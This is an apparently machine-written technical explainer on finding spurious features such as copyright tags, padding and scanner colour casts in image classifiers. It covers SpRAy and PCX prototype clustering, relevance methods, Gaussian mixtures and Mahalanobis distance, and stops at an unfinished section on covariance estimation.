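# Detecting spurious features in image classifiers through clusters of atypical predictions

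## Spurious features, prototypes and atypical predictions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "melanoma", after training on pictures labelled by people. It learns whatever separates the classes in those pictures, which can include features unrelated to the object, such as a watermark, a ruler beside a mole, or the colour cast of one hospital's equipment. Such a classifier often scores well in tests and then fails on pictures where the unrelated feature is missing or appears with a different class. One way to find this fault is to record which internal features the classifier used for each prediction, work out what is typical for each class, and inspect the groups of predictions that differ from it.

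### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering twenty kinds of object that was for years a standard benchmark. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They were compared on average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that do not. The network scored 72.12% over all twenty classes, against 59.99% for the Fisher vector classifier, but on horses the two were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

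Lapuschkin and colleagues used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the model and divides it among the pixels, to see which parts of a picture contributed to the score. In the heatmaps, the neural network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag. The tagged pictures come from the same horse-themed online image repository. To check whether the tag affected the classification, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

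Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the same paper introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of a whole class by similarity. It sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. One had the relevance on horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other scenery of horse shows. The other two centred on the tag, one in portrait-format pictures and one in landscape-format pictures. Neither the raw photographs nor the network's heatmaps formed these groups, so the groups reflected how the Fisher vector classifier decided, not just what was in the pictures.

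Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had already found the tag without clustering, by looking at heatmaps. SpRAy revealed a new spurious feature in the neural network, the model that had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding is mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use that blue border as evidence for "aeroplane". Manual inspection of heatmaps from all twenty classes had missed this. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

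### What counts as spurious

A *spurious feature* correlates with the label in the data, but a correct decision should not depend on it. An *artefact* is a spurious feature that comes from how people made or collected the images, such as the copyright tag or the blue padding. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives medical examples: band-aids that appear mostly beside benign skin lesions, rulers that appear beside malignant ones, and slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners. Some artefacts do carry medical meaning. For example, a dermatologist has a reason to mark the skin with a pen, but the ink does not make the lesion malignant.

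Other spurious features are an ordinary part of the scene. Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water underneath them, a cue that fails when the boat is on land.

The definition concerns the data, not whether a particular model uses the feature. Both classifiers processed horse pictures with the same tags, but only one relied on the tags.

Researchers have several names for what happens when a model does depend on such a feature. "Clever Hans" refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. "Shortcut learning" refers to the same failure, in which the model gives right answers for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the groups working under these and other labels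 mostly cite only their own colleagues. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) found that authors generally use the terms informally, and it links them in one definition, in which spurious correlations in the data lead to shortcuts in the model.

### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing. This test data comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same spurious features, so a model that relies on them also gives correct answers in the test.

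Delzer and Bender built a test case that shows how large the error is. They took images from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue, some healthy and some with breast cancer metastases. They used two hospitals whose slides differ visibly in colour, one tending to pink and the other to purple, and sampled the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the metastases from the other. Class and hospital together divide the images into four groups.

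| Group | Share of training and validation data | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, first hospital | 49% | 392 | 98 | 1,700 |
| Healthy, second hospital | 1% | 8 | 2 | 1,700 |
| Metastases, first hospital | 1% | 8 | 2 | 1,700 |
| Metastases, second hospital | 49% | 392 | 98 | 1,700 |

Delzer and Bender call this the symmetric version, because the imbalance in one class mirrors the imbalance in the other. They trained a ResNet-18, a small standard neural network, on it. As a practitioner would, they kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy on the validation images, which was 99.0%. On the test set, where all four groups are the same size, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group.

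This last figure is the *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group when one splits the images by class and by presence of the spurious feature. (A colour cast has no natural "present" and "absent", so the second split is by hospital.) The model's results are fairly close to those of an imaginary classifier that uses only the hospital's colouring. Such a classifier would be right on both large groups and wrong on both small ones, so it would score 98% on the validation images, 50% on the balanced test set and 0% in the worst group.

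The validation accuracy of 99.0% amounts to two mistakes in 200 images. Delzer and Bender also report validation accuracy by group, which is 75.0% on average and 0% in the worst group. These figures imply that both mistakes fell in one small group, which has only two images, and that the model got both images in the other small group right. With so few images, nobody could tell a systematic fault from bad luck. Training accuracy was no help either, because a network can memorise eight images, and the model scored 100% in every group.

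A weaker imbalance harms performance less. In the asymmetric version of the dataset, only one group is rare, and the model scored 88.5% on validation images, 75.4% on the balanced test set and 42.1% on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy would show whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature, but developers can compute it only if someone has labelled the images for that feature, which requires knowing what it is. Nobody had thought to label horse pictures for copyright tags, for example. A search that starts from the model's behaviour does not require knowing the feature in advance.

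### Concepts, prototypes and atypical predictions

A neural network computes its answer in stages called *layers*. Each layer consists of *units*, and each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into an output called its activation. In image networks, a unit is typically a filter that runs over the whole picture and responds wherever its pattern occurs. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and simple shapes, and those in later layers to something closer to whole objects. A *concept* is what a unit responds to, as far as a person can name it. A concept can also belong to a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of units. People cannot always name what a unit responds to. Pahde and colleagues note that several units may respond to the same thing, and that one unit may respond to several apparently unrelated things.

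*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) builds on these ideas with a method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). For each prediction, PCX computes a *concept relevance vector*, a list of numbers measuring how much each concept in one layer contributed. In one example, a network labels a photograph "flamingo" based on concepts including feathers, red colour and water. From this list alone, it is hard to judge whether water contributed a normal amount for a flamingo prediction.

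To answer this, PCX compares the prediction with others of the same class. The concept relevance vectors of a class tend to form clusters, often more than one, since a network may use one mix of concepts to recognise a flamingo close up and another to recognise a distant one. PCX models the clusters as a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped distributions that can overlap. The centre of each Gaussian is a *prototype*, which represents a typical way of predicting the class. The flamingo photograph was closest to a prototype for flamingos standing in water, though with more relevance on water and less on redness than usual, and Dreyer and colleagues rated it slightly less ordinary than most.

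An *atypical prediction* is one whose concept relevance vector lies far from the prototypes of the predicted class. It can still be correct. Several atypical predictions that resemble one another form an *atypical cluster*. Dreyer and colleagues found such a cluster in the "carton" class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pictures in it showed cats sitting in cartons, and the cat features increased the network's confidence in the label "carton".

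The word "prototype" has another meaning in this field. ProtoPNet, a well-known interpretable network, learns prototypical *parts* of images for each class, such as a bird's head, and classifies a new picture by adding up the evidence from parts that match. Those prototypes are part of the classifier itself. A PCX prototype describes a whole prediction, with the contribution of every concept in the layer, and PCX computes it for an already trained network without changing the network.

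### The assumption, and the route from SpRAy to PCX

The search for atypical clusters assumes, as Pahde and colleagues state explicitly, that a model behaves differently on images that contain the artefact than on clean ones. In the horse example, relevance fell on the tag in images that had one and on hurdles or riders in the others. The assumption can fail when an artefact is so common in a class that using it is the typical behaviour. An atypical prediction may also be sound, for example when a network recognises a disease in a clinically valid way that it rarely uses. An expert therefore needs to examine an atypical cluster before concluding that it reveals a spurious feature.

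How the model's behaviour is described also matters, and methods for describing it have changed. The original SpRAy clusters heatmaps, so it works best when the artefact is in roughly the same place in each image. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) scaled the analysis up to ImageNet, a face dataset and the ISIC 2019 skin lesion dataset, and added ways of correcting the models. They also clustered relevance in inner layers, where position matters less, instead of relevance at the pixels.

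Pahde and colleagues later compared clustering heatmaps with clustering the relevance in an inner layer, using melanoma predictions from a network trained on ISIC 2019. Clustering the heatmaps picked out images with a black circular rim, like the edge of a microscope's view, which is always in the same place. Images with rulers were scattered across the whole plot, but they formed a separate group when Pahde and colleagues clustered the inner-layer relevance.

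PCX also works on inner layers. Its mixture of Gaussians adds an explicit centre for each typical behaviour and a measure of how far any new prediction lies from that centre. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extended PCX from whole-image classification to models that outline regions or locate objects in an image.

To run the check, an analyst chooses a class and a layer, computes the concept relevance vector for each training image of that class, and fits the prototypes. The analyst then measures how far each prediction lies from the prototypes and groups the distant predictions. For each group, the analyst looks at *concept heatmaps*, which mark where in a picture a concept contributed, and at *reference images*, the dataset images for which the concept mattered most. Someone who knows the subject judges whether the feature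 the group shares is spurious. If it is, the analyst finds the other images that contain it, corrects the data or the model, and tests again before anyone deploys the model.

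## Describing each prediction by the concepts it used

To compare predictions, an analyst first has to put them all in the same form. PCX represents each prediction as a concept relevance vector, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute.

On the forward pass, the network turns the image into a score for every class, and the software saves the activations of the chosen layer. Each filter in that layer has one activation per image position. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an older image network that PCX uses for many of its examples, has 512 filters and a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so it produces about 100,000 activations. The backward pass starts from the score of one class, normally the predicted one, and divides it among those activations. Adding up each filter's shares over all positions gives one number per filter, or 512 in total. Each number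 is then divided by the sum of all their absolute values, so it can be read as a percentage and the size of the class score no longer affects the comparison.

### Two ways to divide up the class score

LRP works backwards one layer at a time. Suppose unit $j$ has already received relevance $R_j$. Its input is a sum $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$, where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of a lower unit $i$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. LRP passes $R_j$ down in proportion to these contributions:

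$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by a number near zero and gives this version its name, the epsilon rule. Apart from the effects of $\varepsilon$ and the bias terms (constants that a unit adds whatever its input), the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) relies on this conservation when it sums the relevance that belongs to one concept and treats the total as that concept's contribution to the prediction.

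Input×Gradient is simpler. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the class score, meaning the rate at which the score would change if that activation rose slightly. For filter $i$, with activation $A_{iuv}$ at position $(u,v)$ and class score $g_k$, the pooled relevance is

$$\nu_i = \sum_{u,v} A_{iuv}\, \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial A_{iuv}}$$

The PCX appendix sums over positions in both formulas. Pahde and colleagues instead describe PCX as taking the maximum over positions, and they use the maximum in their own experiments. The choice can matter because a faint colour cast that contributes a little at every position produces a noticeable sum but only a small maximum.

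### A worked example

In a simple example, a layer has three units, which respond to pink feathers, leaves and open sky, and a picture has only two positions, left and right. The "flamingo" score is the sum of all the activations, each multiplied by its unit's weight.

| Unit | Activation (left, right) | Weight for "flamingo" | Relevance (left, right) | Sum | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
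| Pink feathers | 3, 0 | +2 | 6, 0 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Leaves | 1, 1 | −1 | −1, −1 | −2 | −0.25 |
| Open sky | 4, 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 6 − 2 + 0 = 4. The gradient for each activation is the weight, so Input×Gradient gives the relevances in the table. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the epsilon rule gives a relevance of 6 / 4.01 × 4 = 5.985 for the feathers and −1.995 for the leaves. These add up to 3.99, slightly less than the score, and the normalised vector is again 0.75, −0.25 and 0.

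The sky unit accounts for 9 of the picture's total activation of 14, but it has no relevance to "flamingo". If the backward pass had started from a class "airliner" with weights 0, 0 and +1, the sky unit would have received all the relevance. In a deeper network, an active unit can also have no relevance because the units it feeds into are inactive or because its effects cancel out in later layers.

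An experiment by Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, shows the same gap in a trained network, whose activations can encode information that the network does not use. They coloured FashionMNIST's small images of clothing in ten colours and varied how closely colour went with the type of garment. A simple classifier trained on the network's inner activations could identify the colour even when the colours were random and therefore useless for the task. When the classifier used quantities derived from the network's gradients instead, it could identify the colour only to the extent that colour helped with the task.

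The two relevance methods agree in the toy network and nearly agree in many real ones. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains why by showing that, for networks built from piecewise linear functions, the epsilon rule becomes Input×Gradient as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The most common such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The methods differ for other functions. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the epsilon rule amounts to a gradient calculation that replaces the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and ratio are the same. For the SiLU, a smooth curve that EfficientNet uses, an input of −2 gives a ratio of about 0.12 and a slope of about −0.09, which have opposite signs.

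### Which description separates predictions best

Dreyer and colleagues compared six ways of computing the vector on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, all trained on ImageNet. The six were the two methods above, activations pooled by maximum, activations pooled by mean, and two methods that suppress part of the backward signal. Of these last two, Guided Backpropagation is Input×Gradient with negative gradients removed at each ReLU, and the composite version of LRP uses the epsilon rule in the final dense layers but passes on only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. The comparison did not include SHAP or LIME, two popular methods that need many forward passes per image.

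They scored the results on five measures:

- Faithfulness: how far the class score falls when one switches off concepts in order of their relevance in the nearest prototype.
- Stability: how similar the prototypes remain when one computes them from different subsets of the data.
- Sparseness: how far a prototype concentrates on a few concepts instead of spreading evenly over all of them.
- Coverage: how often a new prediction lands on the right prototype, when eight related animal classes have one prototype each. Guessing would give 12.5%.
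- Outlier detection: how well the likelihood under those eight prototypes separates new pictures of the eight classes from pictures of other classes. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The comparison covers 20 ImageNet classes, but coverage and outlier detection use a separate selection of animals. Each cell below lists the values for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order, averaged over each network's layers.

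| Method | Outlier detection | Coverage | Sparseness | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 |
| Input×Gradient | 70.4 / 78.3 / 72.9 | 56.2 / 66.3 / 50.8 | 37.1 / 36.6 / 35.5 | 91.8 / 90.7 / 84.1 | 12.2 / 14.2 / 6.7 |
| LRP, composite | 65.6 / 73.3 / 68.2 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 | 21.0 / 22.8 / 14.0 | 98.1 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 12.6 / 13.6 / 7.5 |
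| Guided Backpropagation | 66.2 / 74.8 / 73.5 | 43.6 / 59.3 / 53.2 | 31.1 / 30.9 / 31.8 | 98.7 / 99.3 / 85.9 | 12.0 / 13.0 / 6.0 |
| Activation, maximum | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 |
| Activation, mean | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |

Relevance clearly beats activation on coverage and outlier detection. Max-pooled activations score 54.3, 57.7 and 57.3 on outlier detection, barely above chance, while the epsilon rule scores 70.9, 78.8 and 82.8. Standard errors for coverage and outlier detection are at most 0.5 points. Relevance has a much smaller advantage in faithfulness.

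On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which use ReLUs, the epsilon rule and Input×Gradient give almost the same results. On EfficientNet, the epsilon rule leads by 10 points in outlier detection and 20 in coverage. EfficientNet's SiLU activations are a likely reason, although it also differs from the other two networks in other ways.

Activations are the most stable, but this is weak evidence in their favour because their low sparseness makes the prototypes nearly uniform, and nearly uniform vectors resemble one another whatever data they come from. The composite rule is also very stable. Practitioners favour it for heatmaps because it removes noise, but here it lowers outlier detection scores by 5 to 15 points. Dreyer and colleagues chose the epsilon rule for the rest of their work.

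### What "outlier" meant in this test

Dreyer and colleagues picked eight classes at random from one family of related animals and used ordinary pictures from five other classes in the same family as outliers. They repeated the draw seven times in each of seven families (terriers, working dogs, birds, fish, primates, cats and snakes), for a total of 49 runs. Their cat family has only thirteen classes, so every cat run used all of them, and the runs differed only in which five were the outliers.

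This is a different task from finding spurious features. A cheetah differs from a Persian cat in many concepts, whereas a horse photograph with a copyright tag may differ from other horse photographs in only one. The test may also overstate how useful relevance is for finding spurious features. As the flamingo and airliner scores showed, the same activations give different relevances depending on the class from which the backward pass starts. If each animal's vector started from the score of its own class, as it does when PCX builds prototypes, then the vector already contained information about the class. Someone looking for spurious features compares predictions of one class, where every vector starts from the same score, so this information can't help separate them.

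The most conspicuous group is also not always the one that matters. When Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to their Camelyon17 images, it grouped them by an unrelated image artefact instead of the colour cast that separated the two hospitals. The images with that artefact stood out more than the genuine minority groups. The PCX comparison is good evidence for describing predictions by relevance instead of activation, but its outlier scores do not estimate how many spurious features the check will find.

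### Which layer to use

Dreyer and colleagues found that later layers generally score better, so the averages in the table understate the best layer's performance. Units in later layers respond to features more like whole objects, but an artefact can be as simple as a change in brightness.

Pahde and colleagues tested this with six artefacts in medical images, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each layer, they used labelled examples to train a direction in the activations, then measured how well it ranked images with the artefact above clean ones. Later layers could pick out chest radiographs with pacemakers, but earlier layers failed. Middle layers were best at locating a printed timestamp within the image, and earlier layers were best at locating a black microscope-like rim. The best layer for finding affected images was not always the best for locating the artefact in them.

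Checking only one layer may therefore miss an artefact that nobody has identified yet. Checking several layers adds little computation, since one backward pass yields relevances for all of them, but people have to spend more time inspecting the additional clusters.

### Single units, directions or sparse autoencoder features

PCX treats each unit as one concept. This needs no further training and loses no information, because the list of units describes the layer's activations exactly. It works less well when a unit responds to several things. In VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues found a unit that responds to spider webs, or more generally to thin lines. In the "carton" class, it probably also responds to the writing on boxes and to a watermark over many of the photographs. Both raise the same entry in the vector, although only the writing is a fair clue that the object is a carton, so two predictions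 made for different reasons can look alike. Redundant units cause the opposite problem by splitting the relevance of one thing among them.

A concept can instead be represented by a direction, which combines several units. If the columns $u^c$ of a matrix $U$ are the chosen directions, the activations are $a = U\nu$, where $\nu_c$ is the amount of concept $c$ in the picture. By the chain rule, the Input×Gradient relevance of that concept is $\nu_c\,(u^c \cdot \nabla_a g_k)$. The relevances add up to the same total as before if the directions reproduce the activations exactly. Some methods, such as non-negative matrix factorisation, find directions that reproduce the activations only approximately.

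In the artefact tests by Pahde and colleagues, trained directions were generally better at finding affected images than the best single unit. But training such a direction requires examples of the artefact, which an analyst lacks at the start of a search. Matrix factorisation and principal component analysis find directions without labels, using statistical regularities in the activations. None of these directions is guaranteed to match the artefact, so someone still has to inspect them.

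Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a newer option. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a dictionary of features. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has units, but only a few are active for any one image. The hope is that each feature then represents one thing. There is some evidence that SAEs can isolate artefacts. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), pathologists looked at the ten tissue patches that most activated each SAE feature and then named the feature. Some features corresponded to artefacts in the slides.

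However, in a broader test, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two large vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the features with attributes that people had annotated, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Combinations of up to three features matched the attributes better than single features did, which suggests that the SAEs often split one concept into several features. On the bird images, all the SAEs matched the attributes much less well than a simple classifier trained on the same outputs with the attribute labels, so the SAEs had no separate feature for much of what the vision models represented.

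Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matching features switched on or off with it. Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test. For one common type of SAE on the bird images, the match with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to the edited pictures peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

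SAEs can also merge concepts that tend to occur together into one feature. This is a problem when looking for spurious features, which by definition tend to occur together with their class. Single units remain a reasonable default for a first search, and an SAE or a set of unsupervised directions is worth adding if the units that matter respond to a mixture of things.

### Why vision transformers are harder

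The three networks in the PCX comparison are all convolutional, but many current models are vision transformers. These cut the image into patches, which exchange information through a mechanism called attention. The strength of each exchange depends on the patches, so attention multiplies two quantities that both vary with the image, but the epsilon rule assumes fixed weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies these products and normalisation layers as the places where LRP needs new rules.

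Normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard size, which can make Input×Gradient relevances add up to zero instead of to the output. For example, if a layer divides one activation by the sum of two, $f = a_1/(a_1 + a_2)$, with $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, the output is 0.75, but the two activations get relevances of 0.1875 and −0.1875. The same happens with any function whose output stays the same when all its inputs grow by the same factor. The usual remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant, here 4, which gives relevances of 0.75 and 0 that add up to the output.

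AttnLRP, a set of LRP rules for transformers, handles attention and normalisation in the standard design but assigns no relevance to positional encodings, the numbers that represent each patch's position in the image. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that heatmaps made only from the relevance of positional encodings were about as good as those from AttnLRP.

Newer designs also merge patches between stages, and AttnLRP has no rule for that step. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to five such networks and compared the total relevance at the input with the class score, using 100 images. The total was zero in four networks and 3.08 times the score in the fifth. The mismatch was not visible in the heatmaps, whose highest point still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of the images. HiLRP adds the missing rules and avoids both the zero totals and the inflated one,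 but its totals at the pixels are still only 13% to 77% of the class score.

The last step of computing a concept relevance vector, dividing by the sum of absolute values, would hide such a failure because it gives every vector the same overall size, even one whose positive and negative entries sum to zero. With a transformer, the analyst should therefore compare the total relevance with the class score before normalising.

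## Building class prototypes and measuring distance from them

PCX fits a separate Gaussian mixture model to the concept relevance vectors of each class, and the analyst decides how many prototypes it has. The fitted mixture assigns a density to every possible vector $\nu$:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Here $k$ is the class and $i$ is the index of a prototype within that class. Each prototype has a mean vector $\mu_i^k$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$, and a weight $\lambda_i^k$ for its share of the class. The weights for each class add up to one. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each concept's relevance and the covariance of each pair of concepts, so it describes how wide the cluster is and in which directions it stretches.

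Nobody knows in advance which vector belongs to which cluster. scikit-learn's guide *Gaussian mixture models* describes the usual solution, expectation-maximization. It starts from rough clusters, by default those found by k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. Expectation-maximization then alternates between computing the probability that each Gaussian produced each vector and adjusting the weights, means and covariances to fit the data better given those probabilities. The result is a local optimum, which small changes cannot improve, so a different start can lead to different prototypes.

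The mean of a cluster usually doesn't match any actual image, so Dreyer and colleagues illustrate a prototype by showing the training images whose vectors lie closest to it.

### Distance, likelihood and the difference vector

Subtracting a prototype from a prediction gives the *difference vector* $\Delta = \nu - \mu$. A positive entry marks a concept that the network overused compared with the prototype, and a negative entry marks one that it underused. Two common formulas turn this vector into a single distance:

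$$d_E = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Delta} \qquad\qquad d_M = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$$

The Euclidean distance $d_E$ treats all concepts alike, while the Mahalanobis distance $d_M$ measures each deviation relative to the normal spread. If the concepts are uncorrelated, $d_M$ is computed by dividing each deviation by the concept's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

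In an invented example, a "carton" prototype has only two concepts. The relevance of cardboard edges has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the relevance of cat faces has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Image | Relevance (edges, cats) | Difference vector | In standard deviations | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
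| A | 0.45, 0.08 | −0.05, +0.03 | −0.5, +0.6 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.20, 0.40 | −0.30, +0.35 | −3, +7 | 0.46 | 7.6 |
| C | 0.35, 0.05 | −0.15, 0 | −1.5, 0 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.50, 0.20 | 0, +0.15 | 0, +3 | 0.15 | 3.0 |

Image A is ordinary and image B is far from the prototype, mostly because of the cat faces. Images C and D are the same Euclidean distance from the prototype, but D's Mahalanobis distance is twice C's because cat relevance normally varies less.

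Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between concepts. Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.8. An image in which both are one standard deviation above the mean has a distance of 1.05. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is 3.2. Dreyer and colleagues point out that splitting the squared distance into a term for each concept and each pair of concepts shows whether the combination is unusual.

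PCX's main score is the log-likelihood of the class, $L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu)$, and a low value means an unusual prediction. For a single Gaussian over $n$ concepts, it is

$$\log \mathcal{N}(\nu;\mu,\Sigma) = -\tfrac{1}{2} d_M^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term falls with distance, and the second is lower for wide clusters. In a mixture, the weights also matter, so a prediction near a rare prototype scores lower than one equally close to a common prototype.

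The difference vector helps explain a low score. In an example from Dreyer and colleagues, VGG-16 correctly classified an ostrich photographed behind a fence, but with an unusually low likelihood. Compared with the nearest prototype, the network had overused a fence concept and underused concepts for the shape of the head. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, a car detector mistook a window on a roof for a white car. PCX marked the prediction as an outlier, and the most overused concept was the side windows of white vehicles.

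### How many prototypes to fit

If the carton example has a second prototype at (0.20, 0.38) with the same spreads, image B is at a distance of only 0.4 from it and no longer counts as atypical. With a weight of 0.9 on the first prototype and 0.1 on the second, B's log-likelihood rises from −25.5 to 1.1, while A's falls only from 3.2 to 3.1. (Log-likelihoods can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed one.) The image and the classifier have not changed, so whether a prediction is atypical depends on the number of prototypes.

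Fitting just one prototype does not avoid the problem, because images like B also affect the mean and covariance. Suppose that some of the carton images cluster around B, with the same spreads as the ordinary ones, and that a single Gaussian has to cover them all. The more common these images are, the less unusual B appears:

| Share of images that resemble B | Mahalanobis distance of B from the single prototype |
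|---|---|
| Almost none | 7.6 |
| 1% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 1.9 |

scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation* warns that the usual covariance estimates are very sensitive to outliers. It describes a robust alternative, the Minimum Covariance Determinant, which looks for a subset of well-behaved observations of a given size and computes the covariance from those. The subset must contain more images than the vector has entries, or its covariance matrix cannot be inverted.

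Dreyer and colleagues varied the number of prototypes per class for 20 ImageNet classes. As the number grew, stability fell, meaning that prototypes from different subsets of the data resembled one another less. Scores for sparseness, coverage and outlier detection rose. Faithfulness hardly changed when they measured it by removing all concepts one after another, but it rose when they removed only the most relevant tenth.

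Using more prototypes per class can reveal useful detail. A single prototype for the "fireboat" class showed boats spraying water, while four prototypes separated boats with and without water jets and distinguished jets of different strengths. But extra prototypes can also hide a spurious feature, as when the real cats in cartons received their own prototype. The higher outlier detection scores do not rule this out, because the outliers in that test came from other classes and were not used to fit the prototypes. Images with a spurious feature are usually in the training data, so they can form a prototype.

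One can choose the number of mixture components with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, or by comparing likelihoods on held-out data. Such a criterion is necessary because, according to scikit-learn's guide, an ordinary mixture always uses all its components. BIC recovers the true number only with plenty of data that really came from Gaussians. A variational mixture model can reduce the weights of surplus components almost to zero, but according to the same guide, the "ideal" number is typically ill-defined in exploratory work. Dreyer and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work.

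The number of prototypes that best fits the data may not be the best for finding spurious features, since a good fit may well include a prototype for cats. A sensible approach is to fit each class more than once, for example with one prototype and with eight, and to inspect prototypes that cover few samples as well as outliers. In the car detector mentioned above, one of four prototypes consisted of blurry cars and covered 11% of the training samples. The developers suggest warning the user whenever a new prediction is assigned to it.

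### What Gaussian mixtures add to k-means

k-means could also supply the prototypes, with Euclidean distance as the measure. To find out what the mixture adds, Dreyer and colleagues compared both methods with a hybrid that takes its centres from the mixture but ignores the covariances. They used the same animal classes as in their comparison of relevance methods. The cells again list VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over layers.

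| Prototypes and measure | Coverage | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, Euclidean distance | 55.7 / 62.8 / 66.9 | 69.0 / 76.7 / 77.6 |
| Gaussian mixture, Euclidean distance | 56.1 / 63.9 / 68.6 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 77.7 |
| Gaussian mixture, log-likelihood | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 |

For outlier detection, the mixture's centres are hardly better than those of k-means. Nearly all the improvement comes from the covariances, which add about 2 points on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 and 5 on EfficientNet. For coverage, both the centres and the covariances help, though the total gain on VGG-16 is only 0.7 points. Covariances helped outlier detection most when there were few prototypes, presumably because shape matters more for a single broad cluster than for several compact ones.

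k-means is therefore a reasonable fallback. It loses some accuracy, but it does not require a covariance matrix.

### Why covariance estimates fail with few images

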